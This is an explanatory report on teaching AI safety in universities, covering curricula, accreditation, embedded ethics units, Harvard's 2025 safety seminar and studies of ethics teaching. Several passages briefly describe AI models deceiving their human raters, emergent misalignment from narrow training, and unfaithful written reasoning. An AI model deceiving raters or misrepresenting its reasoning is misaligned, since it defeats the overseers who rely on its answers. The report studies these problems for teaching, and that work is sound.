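Many future employees of frontier developers are now studying computer science or AI. If newcomers are the easiest to influence, as the Harvard book talk suggests, teaching these students about safety research is a promising lever. Universities can add safety research to their degrees in several ways, which differ in speed and in how many students they reach. The table's times for electives and textbooks are rough estimates.

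| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum guidelines | A task force of professional societies | About ten years between editions | Departments can ignore them |
| Accreditation | The accreditor and its member societies | About two years from public draft to first use | Criteria name only broad topics |
| Required course | The department and university committees | One to two years for a whole new degree | Full timetables |
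| Elective | Usually one professor, with the department's consent | Under a year | Few qualified teachers |
| Unit inside a technical course | The professor who runs the course | About a term | Somebody has to prepare and teach it |
| Textbook | The author, then each professor | Years to write, a term to adopt | The research moves faster than the book |

### Curriculum guidelines

About once a decade, professional societies publish recommendations on what a computer science degree should contain. The latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023; Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024), comes from a joint task force of the Association for Computing Machinery, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It lists 270 hours of core teaching that every graduate should have had, including 12 on AI and 18 on a separate subject called Society,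 Ethics, and the Profession.

Machine learning takes four of the 12 AI hours, and applications and societal impact take three. Those three hours must cover at least one worked application, an overview of image generators and language models, and ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy, regulation and sustainability. The core AI topics do not include alignment, scalable oversight or dangerous-capability testing, and interpretable machine learning is optional. An instructor could fairly teach the example of the assistant that fools its raters under the core heading "unintended consequences", but the guidelines do not require it. The ethics subject has eleven units, on topics such as privacy, intellectual property and the history of computing, and none of them has AI in its title.

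Very few outsiders formally reviewed the AI chapter. The task force invited one expert to review the first draft and recorded no review. It invited ten to review the second draft and received two reviews. Separately, it asked 182 educators which core topics, across all subjects, every graduate needs. If two safety researchers volunteered to review the AI chapter in the next edition, they could double the number of formal reviews. A professional society or a funder could arrange this with little effort.

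The curriculum guidelines may also be a weak lever. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, could not find a documented case of a university applying them to its whole curriculum, though departments may well use parts of them. On the usual timetable, the next edition would appear in the early 2030s. Kumar and colleagues expected AI to advance beyond what their guidelines cover and urged teachers to consider adding new advances themselves, so a professor who wants to teach alignment can do so before the next edition.

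### Accreditation

Accreditors have more power, because they can withhold approval from a degree that fails to meet their criteria. ABET accredits computing degrees at universities that apply. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) already require that graduates can make informed judgments "based on legal and ethical principles" and that degrees cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. ABET specifies the topics, and universities choose which courses cover them.

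ABET is preparing criteria for degrees with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their titles. Such criteria usually start in a member society, then need a commission's approval and two readings before a final vote (CSAB, 2026). ABET released the AI draft for comment in October 2025, and its computing commission approved a version in July 2026. CSAB, the lead society for computing, expects the final vote on 6 November 2026. The criteria would first apply to university reviews in 2027–28.

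The October draft would require at least 42 credit hours of AI coursework and lists seven fundamental topics, the last of which is "Ethics and responsible AI". It sets no minimum time for any of them. A department could probably meet the ethics requirement with a few lectures on biased hiring software, and an ABET reviewer would have no grounds to object if it didn't teach alignment.

A later change of wording could matter more than the ethics topic. Under the October draft, graduates should be able to "design and implement" AI systems. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) changes this to "design, implement, and evaluate". Testing a system for dangerous behaviour is a form of evaluation, so a department that wanted to teach it could point to a requirement its accreditor already checks.

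A separate proposal would add the responsible use of AI to the topics for every accredited computing degree, with a final decision due in autumn 2027, according to CSAB. The word "use" suggests that the topic is aimed more at people who work with AI tools than at people who train models. Accreditation is also voluntary, and a famous department whose graduates already find jobs at frontier developers may see little reason to apply.

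### Required courses

Muzny and colleagues searched the websites of 569 US universities, which together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. By April 2026 they had found 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors, and could analyse the requirements of 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

| Required course | AI majors (66) | AI minors (87) |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics | 37.9% | 24.1% |

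Twenty-five majors and twenty-one minors required an AI ethics course. The researchers read lists of requirements, so they would have missed ethics taught in other courses. They also left out AI degrees run by departments outside computing.

Muzny and colleagues had no category for safety courses. They would have filed one under responsible and ethical AI, or perhaps under miscellaneous AI, so their figures do not measure how many degrees require or offer one. The 37.9% is the share of majors that require some kind of AI ethics, and the share that require safety research could be far lower.

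The average AI major specifies about 18 credits of AI courses, or roughly six three-credit courses, so a compulsory safety course would either displace one of them or leave students with less choice. Minors have even less room, and 59 of the 87 require only one specific course. A new major typically spends one to two years in university committees, and departments can avoid some of that delay by offering a concentration inside an existing degree instead.

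Staffing is the other constraint. Kumar and colleagues describe departments that are strained by rapid growth in student numbers and struggle to hire because people with advanced computing degrees are in high demand elsewhere. They add that universities should acknowledge and support the work of keeping courses up to date. Lecturers who get no credit for updating a course have good reason to reuse the old one.

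### Why an ethics course need not cover safety

AI ethics courses mostly cover whether a system treats people fairly and who is responsible for the harm it does. Safety researchers study whether a system will do what its developers intended, and how anyone could tell. A student can learn to compute several measures of fairness for a hiring algorithm without learning why training an assistant on human ratings might teach it to deceive.

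Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) collected 24 syllabuses from 16 US institutions for *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*. Among the 18 graduate courses, the most common themes were fairness (10 courses), ethics (8), transparency (5) and accountability (4). Robustness and explainability, which overlap with safety research, also appeared.

The sample shows that a university can run a serious course on AI ethics, of the kind Muzny and colleagues would count, that centres on fairness. It can't show how often ethics courses cover safety, because Andrews and colleagues found many of the syllabuses by searching for phrases such as "fairness in AI course syllabus", which favours courses about fairness. They also used a language model to identify themes, and its output at one stage included extra syllabuses that didn't exist, so they checked the reported counts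 by hand.

Only four of the 24 courses used the most common main text, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which is about harm from algorithms already in use. Three used *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, and two used Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Because so few courses share a main text, adding a chapter on AI safety to any one book would not reach most ethics students.

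Textbook authors may find it easier to get safety into general AI courses. The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, has a chapter on the philosophy, ethics and safety of AI, but it is the 27th of 28, so a one-term course may not reach it. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is a whole book on safety. Such books date quickly, and Harvard's first safety seminar in 2025 relied on recent papers.

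### Units inside technical courses

Embedded ethics is taught within existing technical courses, so it doesn't need a new slot in a full timetable. Harvard began a pilot in spring 2017, and *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) describes how it ran in 14 courses over three semesters. The pilot's founders had noticed that even students who cared about ethics forgot it once they had a technical problem to solve. They hoped that practice across many courses would make ethical reasoning a habit.

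1. Before the term starts, the professor and a philosopher choose an ethical issue that the technical material raises. The philosopher is an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher.
2. The philosopher prepares one or two classes on the issue and teaches them.
3. Students complete an assignment on it, which works best when it counts towards the grade.
4. The professor attends the classes and mentions the issue at other points in the course, so that students do not take it for an optional extra.

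In the machine-learning course, students compared theories of wrongful discrimination and discussed COMPAS, a program that judges use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. They then designed a hiring algorithm and defended their choices. The programming-languages unit was closer to safety research because it raised a question similar to the alignment problem. Students had just learned to verify that a program meets its specification, and the philosopher asked what a specification would need to contain for the program to behave in a morally acceptable way.

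A professor typically spends about three hours on an ethics unit. The philosopher spends much longer, working 14 to 20 hours a week on three or four units a term. Over a 13-week term, that is 45 to 90 hours per unit, all of which needs funding. A repository of old units reduces the work needed for later ones. Grosz and colleagues also had trouble recruiting philosophers, because the philosophy department needed its doctoral students for its own courses. Some computer scientists were reluctant to discuss ethics in front of a class, and some philosophers worried that they knew too little about computing.

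A philosopher can lead a discussion of discrimination after some technical preparation, but a safety unit, such as a class on how training can reward deception, would need someone who has trained models. Those people are scarcer than philosophers and can often earn more outside a university. But a computer science professor may be more comfortable with a technical safety problem than with moral philosophy, and could eventually teach the unit alone.

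The main advantage of adding safety to compulsory machine-learning courses is that more majors require them. Muzny and colleagues found that 77% of the 66 AI majors, or about 51, require a machine-learning course, while 25 require AI ethics. A safety unit in every compulsory machine-learning course would therefore reach students in about twice as many majors as one in every compulsory ethics course, and would reach them while they are learning to train models. Kumar and colleagues advise teaching ethics alongside the methods it concerns whenever possible, instead of in a separate session.

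Embedded units last only one or two classes, which is enough to introduce students to the material and perhaps give them a basic understanding of it. In every pilot course at Harvard, more than 80% of students found the embedded classes interesting, but this does not show that they will behave differently as engineers.

### Harvard's first AI safety seminar

In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught Harvard's first course devoted to AI safety. It was an elective research seminar for a mostly graduate-level class. An interest form received responses from 274 people, and 69 took the course.

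Applicants first had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The staff chose students based on their score on this task, their interest and their background.

Replication was also the midterm assignment. Students picked one of five suggested papers, reproduced its main result and added a small variation of their own, such as a different model, dataset or prompt wording. The head teaching assistant thought universities could do valuable work of this kind, since many safety papers report that a method worked without establishing when it fails.

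For the final project, most students formed groups of two to four. Each group wrote a one-page proposal, met a teaching assistant to discuss it, and produced a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. Some groups extended a replication. One of these groups examined whether a language model's written reasoning is the reasoning that led to its answer. Others attempted new research, including two groups that tried to identify an unknown model with as few questions as possible.

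Replication is easier to grade than an open-ended essay, because staff can compare the student's figure with the published one. It is also better evidence of understanding than a survey in which people rate their own knowledge. However, in group work one member can do most of the thinking, and an AI coding tool may be able to rerun the code released with a paper. The compulsory twist was partly a defence against such tools, but it will work less well as they improve.

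Barak reimbursed groups for their computing costs, up to about $50 for the midterm and $500 for the final project, and most spent much less. If every group had two to four members, the class could have claimed at most roughly $10,000 to $19,000. Staff time was probably the greater expense. At least four people helped Barak run the course, and the head teaching assistant, who met most of the project groups, spent a lot of time on it.

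#### What the evaluations can show

Two anonymous questionnaires followed. Harvard's official one got 35 responses (51% of the class), and a second from the course staff got 21 (30%). Nobody knows how many students answered both, so between 35 and 56 answered at least one.

Students praised the guest lectures, the range of topics and the practical assignments. They complained that staff had announced the final projects and grading criteria too late and scattered information over too many websites. They also wanted more technical depth. This feedback is useful even from half a class, because an organiser can fix late announcements without knowing exactly how many students objected to them.

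The responses are much weaker evidence that the course changed anyone. Many students reported a clearer view of what safety research involves, and some became more interested in doing it. Others wrote that their overall position had hardly changed, or that the course had confirmed an interest they already had. The staff used ChatGPT to summarise the 21 responses to their own questionnaire, and the summary uses "many" and "some" without giving counts, so "many" could mean eight students or eighteen.

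The whole evaluation is also subject to selection effects. Every student had expressed interest in AI safety and reproduced a safety result before the first class, and those who enjoyed the course may have been the most likely to fill in the forms. The staff published no comparison with the roughly 200 people who expressed interest but did not take the course. The questionnaires did not follow students into jobs, so they don't show whether students used what they learned at work. The students' published papers and posters show that some of them could do safety research by December, but not how many could already do so in September.

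With this many applicants, the course staff could run a much better test. They could use the entry task to decide who is capable of taking the course, then allocate places by lottery among those who pass. A year later, they could ask both winners and losers to explain a recent safety result, and find out what each had worked on since. Any difference between the groups too large to be due to chance would be an effect of the course.

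#### An instructor with ties to a developer

One critic objected to the course's closeness to OpenAI, which has written about developing AI that can build more capable versions of itself, known as recursive self-improvement. The critic considered this extremely dangerous and worried that a course with such ties would dismiss the danger and focus on immediate harms that could embarrass AI companies.

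Another commenter replied that the tie need not be a problem if the instructor makes clear that working with a leading developer is controversial and that many reasonable people consider these companies highly irresponsible. The commenter was more concerned that people who take the risks very seriously rarely get to teach such courses, because few of them hold posts in computer science departments.

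In the course evaluations, students wanted more time to question the guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims, and a few felt that recording nearly every session had discouraged candid discussion. This feedback is limited evidence and does not prove that anyone steered the course away from criticism of OpenAI. The syllabus and recorded lectures are public, so critics can check what the speakers left out. A course could allow this scrutiny without discouraging candour by recording the lecture and switching off the camera for the discussion.

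Ties to industry also bring in researchers who can describe their own current work, which students valued. A department could keep that benefit and answer much of the objection by also inviting critics of the developers and asking instructors to declare their employment in the syllabus.

### A different kind of course

In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) mapped six courses using syllabuses, assignments and course descriptions. They found that one of these, Human-Centered AI, apparently taught at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, starts from harms to people and connects them directly to choices about design, data, models or evaluation. The course then links these to the professional skills needed to address them.

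The other courses often did only part of this. Courses with strong technical content usually explained harms clearly but paid less attention to governance and communication, while those with strong social criticism discussed harms at length but did not always explain the technical causes. Zare and colleagues saw the best connections in courses built around cases or projects. Their study is a work in progress and covers only six courses. They judged the courses by their documents, so the study can't show with certainty what students learned.

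The Harvard seminar also relied on projects, but its students began with a technical result and tested how far it held, which trains people to do safety research. Human-Centered AI teaches a more general skill, tracing a harm back to a human decision, which an engineer could use on any product. Students who took only the Charlotte course might never encounter the research on deception or oversight, though they might get more practice in explaining a hazard to a manager or a regulator than those who took only the Harvard course.

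Harvard's course would be harder to copy widely. Its head teaching assistant thought it would have gone less well with undergraduates, because it played down grades and depended on students who wanted to learn. Famous guest speakers helped, but the assistant thought a similar course could do well without them. Barak's team has put the course materials online, and a grantmaker has offered to help with administrative costs at other research universities. A university that accepts the offer still has to find a professor and several assistants who know the research and have time to teach it.

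## Whether ethics and safety teaching changes what engineers do

Nobody appears to have measured whether graduates of the Harvard seminar, or of any other course on AI safety, go on to train or test AI systems differently. Researchers have studied ethics teaching in computer science more closely, and their results give a rough idea of how much a few hours of class can change.

These studies measured attitudes, moral reasoning, intentions in imagined situations, or conduct at work. Improving one may not improve the others. A student can agree that designers share responsibility for harm, reason well about an example in class, and still keep quiet about a faulty product that her manager wants to release. Most of the evidence concerns attitudes because they are the easiest to measure.

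### Attitudes after a few hours of class

Northeastern University in Boston adds short ethics units to its computing courses. In autumn 2021, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues surveyed students before and after the units, and they reported the results in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2023). They registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding answers in advance, which stopped them from choosing whichever analysis looked best afterwards.

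Each unit took at most two class periods. In the introductory AI course, students discussed how a self-driving car should choose between endangering different people, then looked for sources of bias in automated decisions. For homework, they spent about an hour on an AI application of their choice, listing the people it would affect, the conflicts between them, and the worst that could happen if it spread widely.

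The classes had 416 students in total, of whom 329 answered the first survey and 335 the second. Kopec and colleagues excluded students who skipped the unit, rushed through the questions or did not complete exactly one survey before the unit and one after. This left 189 pairs of answers. Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column of the table shows each change divided by the largest change the scale allowed.

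| Statement | Before | After | Already at the desired end of the scale | Share of possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technology design is value-laden at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 | 25% | 30% |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | 64% | 19% |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.61 | 50% | 24% |
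| Designers need the work of experts from several disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 61% | 15% |
| Check question: before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | not reported | 6% |

The largest change was on whether design is value-laden, meaning that design choices favour some values or interests over others. Students agreed less with this statement beforehand than with the others they were meant to accept, so their answers had more room to rise. Because of this ceiling effect, a student who answers 5 before the unit can't give a higher answer after it, however much she learns. The average on the moral implications of design started at 4.57, so it could have risen by at most 0.43 even if the unit had persuaded everyone. Kopec and colleagues suggest that a seven-point scale might have picked up more change. It would detect change in students who had rounded a mild doubt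 up to 5, but not in those who already agreed entirely.

The check question is about the past, so the unit should not have changed the answers. But the average answer rose by 0.08, the same increase as for agreement about moral implications. When Kopec and colleagues compared each attitude with the check question, only the changes on value-laden design and on the law remained statistically significant.

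The study had no control group, so those two changes could also have come from the rest of the course or from events outside it. The unit taught students that design is value-laden, and some may have agreed with the statement because they remembered the lesson, which would show understanding more than acceptance.

Students also said the unit had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (an average of 4.03). They did not think it had improved their programming (2.58), which Kopec and colleagues take as a sign that students weren't simply trying to please them. The low score does show that students weren't agreeing with everything, but a student who wanted to please an ethics lecturer would have no reason to claim that the unit had improved her programming.

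#### A comparison group at Toronto

The University of Toronto's programme did use a comparison group in its first study, published by Diane Horton and colleagues in 2022. *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of that paper, gives the design and the main figures. One introductory course included two units on COVID-19 contact tracing, in which students had to argue on behalf of an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who valued privacy above all. The comparison group was students in a different introductory course with no ethics unit.

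| Group | Students | Score before (maximum 42) | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics units | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 |
| No ethics units | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 |

The score combines six questions about students' interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The taught group gained 3.9 points more than the comparison group, which is more than half a standard deviation. General events in the news are unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups were measured over the same term.

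Horton and colleagues did not assign students to the courses at random. Women made up 24% of the taught group and 38% of the comparison group, and students who were the first in their family to attend university made up 6% and 15%. The two groups started with nearly equal scores, but students who chose different courses may have responded differently to the same teaching. The score also measures confidence, and a confident student may overlook a problem that a nervous one would notice.

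Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied students who had ethics units in several courses. In *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, they concluded that a modest number of units, spread over a degree, may be enough to maintain students' interest and confidence. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) summarise the study's results in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*. Scores rose after the first unit, but more units in the same semester produced no further gain. Scores fell between semesters, and a later unit restored them.

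A survey taken just after a unit therefore overstates how much of its effect will last. This favours teaching one safety unit in each year of a degree over three in a single term, at least if the aim is to keep students interested. Technical knowledge may build up differently, since a second unit on interpretability could teach a student something new even if she became no more interested in safety.

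#### Confidence in technical solutions

Teaching can also strengthen beliefs the teacher did not intend to encourage. For *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. People who had taken a course on computing ethics or professionalism felt better able to deal with ethical issues, and expected employers to respond better when someone raised them. They also tended to believe more strongly that technology can solve any problem, for instance that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how it was collected. Taking a course was a little over half as strongly associated with this belief as with feeling able to deal with ethical issues (standardised coefficients of 0.17 and 0.30, respectively).

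The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the courses caused either belief. Optimistic people may be more likely to take an ethics course and to trust both their employers and technology. Still, safety instructors have particular reason to watch for this effect because they teach technical remedies, and students who see only successful methods could come to trust them too much. Replicating published results, as the Harvard students did, is one way to show where a method stops working.

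### Moral reasoning

Tests of reasoning are harder to do well on by guessing what the lecturer wants to hear. Swann and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and asks people which considerations matter most in deciding them. They compared a full-semester ethics course, an engineering course with one ethics unit, and a class with no ethics teaching. Students in the full course improved more than those who took the single unit, but neither group improved significantly more than the untaught class.

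A few hours of ethics teaching probably can't change how an adult reasons about moral questions in general. But the test would also miss some useful learning, because its dilemmas are general. A student could learn to recognise a hazard in her own branch of engineering without scoring any higher.

The result is less discouraging for safety teaching than for ethics teaching. To learn that human ratings can reward a deceptive answer, an engineer needs to understand how training works, but she doesn't need a better grasp of moral principles. An instructor can test that understanding directly by giving her an unfamiliar training set-up and asking what could go wrong.

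An engineer who has been taught ethics may still not look for problems without a prompt. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) describes the embedded-ethics movement's central belief as being that its graduates will reason ethically about the systems they build. The paper proposes a study of whether students carry ethical reasoning into later technical courses, because its authors knew of no test of this for courses in theoretical computer science.

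Evidence from other sciences suggests that the form of teaching matters. Alison Antes and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for scientists and found a modest benefit overall. Programmes did better when they used cases and had participants practise making decisions. Separate seminars did better than teaching embedded in existing courses. Logan Watts and colleagues' *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017) pooled 66 studies with about 10,000 participants and reached a more favourable conclusion, with larger benefits in recent programmes.

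The advantage of separate seminars weakens the case for adding safety to compulsory machine-learning courses. It may partly be a selection effect, since people who choose a seminar may be keener to learn than those required to take a course. If the advantage is real, a department has to weigh a larger effect on a few students against a smaller one on all of them. Both reviews also combine different outcomes, including knowledge, attitudes and decisions in test cases, so a good average result does not show that scientists behaved better in the laboratory.

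### Intentions and the ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which helped write the curriculum guidelines, also publishes a code of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading the code affects what people say they would do. Their 63 students and 105 professional developers imagined starting as lead developer at a company. The researchers told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it.

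Each participant then chose one of two actions, or said they were unsure, in each of 11 situations. McNamara and colleagues took most of these situations from questions programmers had posted online about subjects such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting a problem. The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for either students or professionals. The website recorded how long students spent on the background pages, and dropping the two who had barely looked at them did not change the result.

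The study randomly assigned who saw the code, so its comparison is fairer than those at Northeastern and Toronto, but its groups were small. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it could reliably detect a difference in a single situation only if the difference was around 27 percentage points or more. Among the students, the threshold was about 35 points. The study would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the minds of one developer in ten.

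Both groups also believed they worked for a company with strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested what the code adds to such a reminder, which may have had an effect on its own. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the 105 professionals, 42 (40%) said they would write such software. The proportion was 43% among those who had seen the code of ethics and 38% among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the students, 12 of 63 (19%) said they would write it.

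When McNamara and colleagues asked students afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of the 19 had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions when they can connect them to a well-known case. Teaching such cases would be easy, but the students were not randomly assigned to know the story. Students who follow such news may already be more careful, and a student who had just agreed to cheat had a reason not to mention the case.

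For safety research, the experiment is better evidence on whether published principles work than on whether a technical course would. A code of ethics can require engineers to avoid harm without specifying which tests would reveal it. Field's short readings also had no detectable effect on AI researchers, but again the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Neither study included practice, feedback or repeated teaching, so neither rules out an effect from a course that does.

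McNamara and colleagues measured intentions because people in their pilot interviews were reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions. Participants couldn't lose their jobs for refusing a request from an imagined company, so the share of developers who would write the cheating software under real pressure could be higher than the 40% who said they would. However, some of that 40% might refuse if the car were real.

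### Conduct at work

Toronto's third study came closest to measuring conduct. In *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined whether students who had taken ethics units recognised ethical issues more readily on industrial or research placements, whether they thought the units had helped them deal with those issues, and whether they went on to learn more about ethics on their own. The results suggested that the units could have these benefits, but Horton and colleagues wrote that the question needed further assessment.

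Horton later put the conclusion more firmly, saying in the University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* that the team has evidence that students are "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". The programme's own description, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, gives examples from internships. A data engineer said that earlier units had helped them recognise personal data of uncertain origin and handle it more carefully. Another student added accessibility features that the job did not require.

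These quotations give examples of students using what they learned, which is more informative than another average on a five-point scale. But the institute selected them, so they don't show how often students acted this way. The students also had to guess what they would have done without the units. Someone who has just learned the phrase "personal data" may credit the class for a precaution she would have taken anyway.

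Neither student described having to overrule anyone. An intern can often handle data more carefully without asking permission, but a researcher at a frontier developer who wants another month of tests needs other people to agree. The Toronto examples are therefore most relevant to precautions that take little effort and that one engineer can take alone, such as adding a test or recording a doubtful result.

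Confidence may help people take such steps. Padiyath and colleagues found that, among 132 people who had noticed an ethical problem at work, those who had acted on it felt more capable and thought employers were more responsive. The action may have come first, since someone who complains and gets a good response has reason to feel more confident. Padiyath and colleagues did not report whether people who had taken an ethics course were more likely to have acted.

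#### Choosing an employer

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Participants ranked pay, location, work-life balance, workplace culture, professional development and ethical concerns. Pay came first with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last at 5.01.

Sixty-five percent of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When respondents had applied to a company whose conduct conflicted with a concern they had expressed, the survey showed them examples of that conduct. Only 55% then said they were less likely to apply there. Others argued that somebody else would do the work if they refused, that all large companies behave the same way, or that lawmakers should deal with the problem.

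Nearly all of these students attended universities with compulsory ethics teaching, so the survey has no untaught group for comparison. Without the teaching, they might have ranked ethics just as low or even lower. The results show only that students who are taught ethics can still treat it as a minor consideration in choosing a job. The sample was also small and consisted of people who had answered an email or an online post.

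Job applications are an even less reliable measure of whether teaching works in AI safety. Someone who worries about a frontier developer may refuse to work there, or may join its safety team because of that worry. An evaluation of a safety course should therefore check what the graduate does next before counting either choice as a success.

The survey found that respondents underestimated how many others in their field shared their concerns, a mistake a lecturer could easily correct. 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field as a whole felt that way. For companies that damage people's mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. If engineers keep quiet because they think nobody agrees with them, showing them their colleagues' real views could help create the kind of norm Baum had in mind, though Abdalla and colleagues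 did not test this.

#### The power to act

Some engineers notice a problem and care about it but still can't change anything. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, 123 of whom said their software had ethical issues. Of these, 61% felt that others valued their opinions on these issues, and about a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. Nearly a fifth rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.

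Some of Volkswagen's software engineers objected to its emissions-cheating device, as McNamara and colleagues recount, but they went to management and not to the authorities. An ethics course would have added little to their understanding of whether the device was wrong. Knowing whom to tell once management had refused to listen, and having legal protection if they did so, might have helped them more. Abdalla and colleagues looked at the ethics syllabuses of the six universities with the most respondents and found only one that explicitly treated students as people with moral responsibilities in their future jobs.

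### Dual-use teaching in the life sciences

Biologists have faced a similar problem with dual-use research, which serves a good purpose but could also help someone cause harm. A study of how a virus spreads, for example, might help both a vaccine developer and someone building a weapon. Dual-use research is closer to AI safety than most computing ethics is, because the harm could be catastrophic and the researchers usually mean well.

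In *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences* (2005), Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert reported on seminars they had run in British university departments. They found little evidence that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat or thought that life science research contributed to it. Few seemed familiar with the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and had been in force for 30 years. Dando, Rappert and others then promoted teaching on dual-use risk, and a group at the University of Bradford helped produce free lecture materials for any university to use.

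Like newcomers to AI safety, these biologists lacked exposure to the subject, so they could learn something new from a single seminar. The seminars also show that scientists in the laboratory may not know about decades of official agreement unless somebody teaches them. They are weaker evidence that teaching works, because they revealed what scientists didn't know but could not establish whether those scientists later chose safer experiments.

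### A trial that would settle more

A university could learn much more about safety teaching by combining the best features of these studies. It would need random assignment, as in the ACM experiment, a delay before the main test, and a task in which students have to act instead of giving an opinion. The trial could follow these steps:

1. Several universities randomly assign classes in compulsory machine-learning courses to a two-session safety unit or to an equally long unit on another subject, such as the energy that training consumes.
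2. Six months later, in a different course, all the students complete a graded exercise that does not mention safety. They have to recommend one of two versions of an AI assistant for release. Ordinary raters prefer the version that gives confident but wrong answers, and a separate file of expert checks reveals the errors.
3. Markers who don't know which unit each student took record whether the student opened the file, reported the errors and recommended the other version.
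4. The students then explain in writing why high ratings can be misleading.
5. A year later, the universities ask placement supervisors, who also don't know which unit each student took, whether the student had raised any problems or added any tests.

The exercise would test separately whether students understand the material and whether they use it. A student who never opens the file in the second step but explains the problem perfectly in the fourth has learned the material without applying it. If many students did this, instructors would know to spend less time on explanation and more on practice.

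The trial would have to be larger than the existing studies, though not impossibly large. Suppose that 20% of untaught students report the errors and the safety unit raises this to 30%. If the universities could assign students individually, about 290 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, however, so assigning whole classes requires more people. With 30 students per class and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the number rises by a factor of

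1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45.

Each group would then need about 710 students, or 24 classes, for a total of roughly 1,440 students. A few large universities could together recruit enough, since the Toronto programme alone has more than 10,000 enrolments a year, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Making the exercise part of a required course would also avoid the loss of data seen at Northeastern, where fewer than half of the students provided a usable pair of answers.

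The universities could also imitate commercial pressure by offering half the students in each group, chosen at random, extra marks for submitting the exercise early. If the taught students checked the file when they had time but ignored it when early submission earned extra marks, the unit would have improved their understanding without preparing them to work at a company racing its competitors. Testing whether pressure weakens the effect of teaching by ten percentage points would take about four times as many students.

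## Fellowships, short courses and student groups

A student whose degree leaves out AI safety can join a reading group, take a free online course or apply for a fellowship. Field-building is the organised effort to bring such students into safety research and help them advance in it. A university that adds a safety unit to a degree hopes to change how engineers do jobs they would have taken anyway, whereas field-builders mostly want people to change jobs and usually measure success by how many do.

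### From a reading group to a job

Suppose a computer science student has just heard of AI safety. Her route into the field might look like this:

1. She joins a reading group at her university or takes an online course. BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, offers a free 90-minute introduction and longer courses that people take in small groups.
2. She learns practical skills at a bootcamp. ML4Good runs nine-day camps for about 20 people and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course or a student group. ARENA, a longer bootcamp in London, teaches the machine-learning engineering that safety experiments require.
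3. She spends a few months on a part-time research project with a mentor, for instance through SPAR, which works online.
4. She wins a place on a full-time fellowship such as MATS, where she spends ten weeks on research under a mentor from a frontier developer or a safety organisation.
5. She applies for jobs with a paper and her mentor's reference. If she already has a job, BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave one to enter the field.

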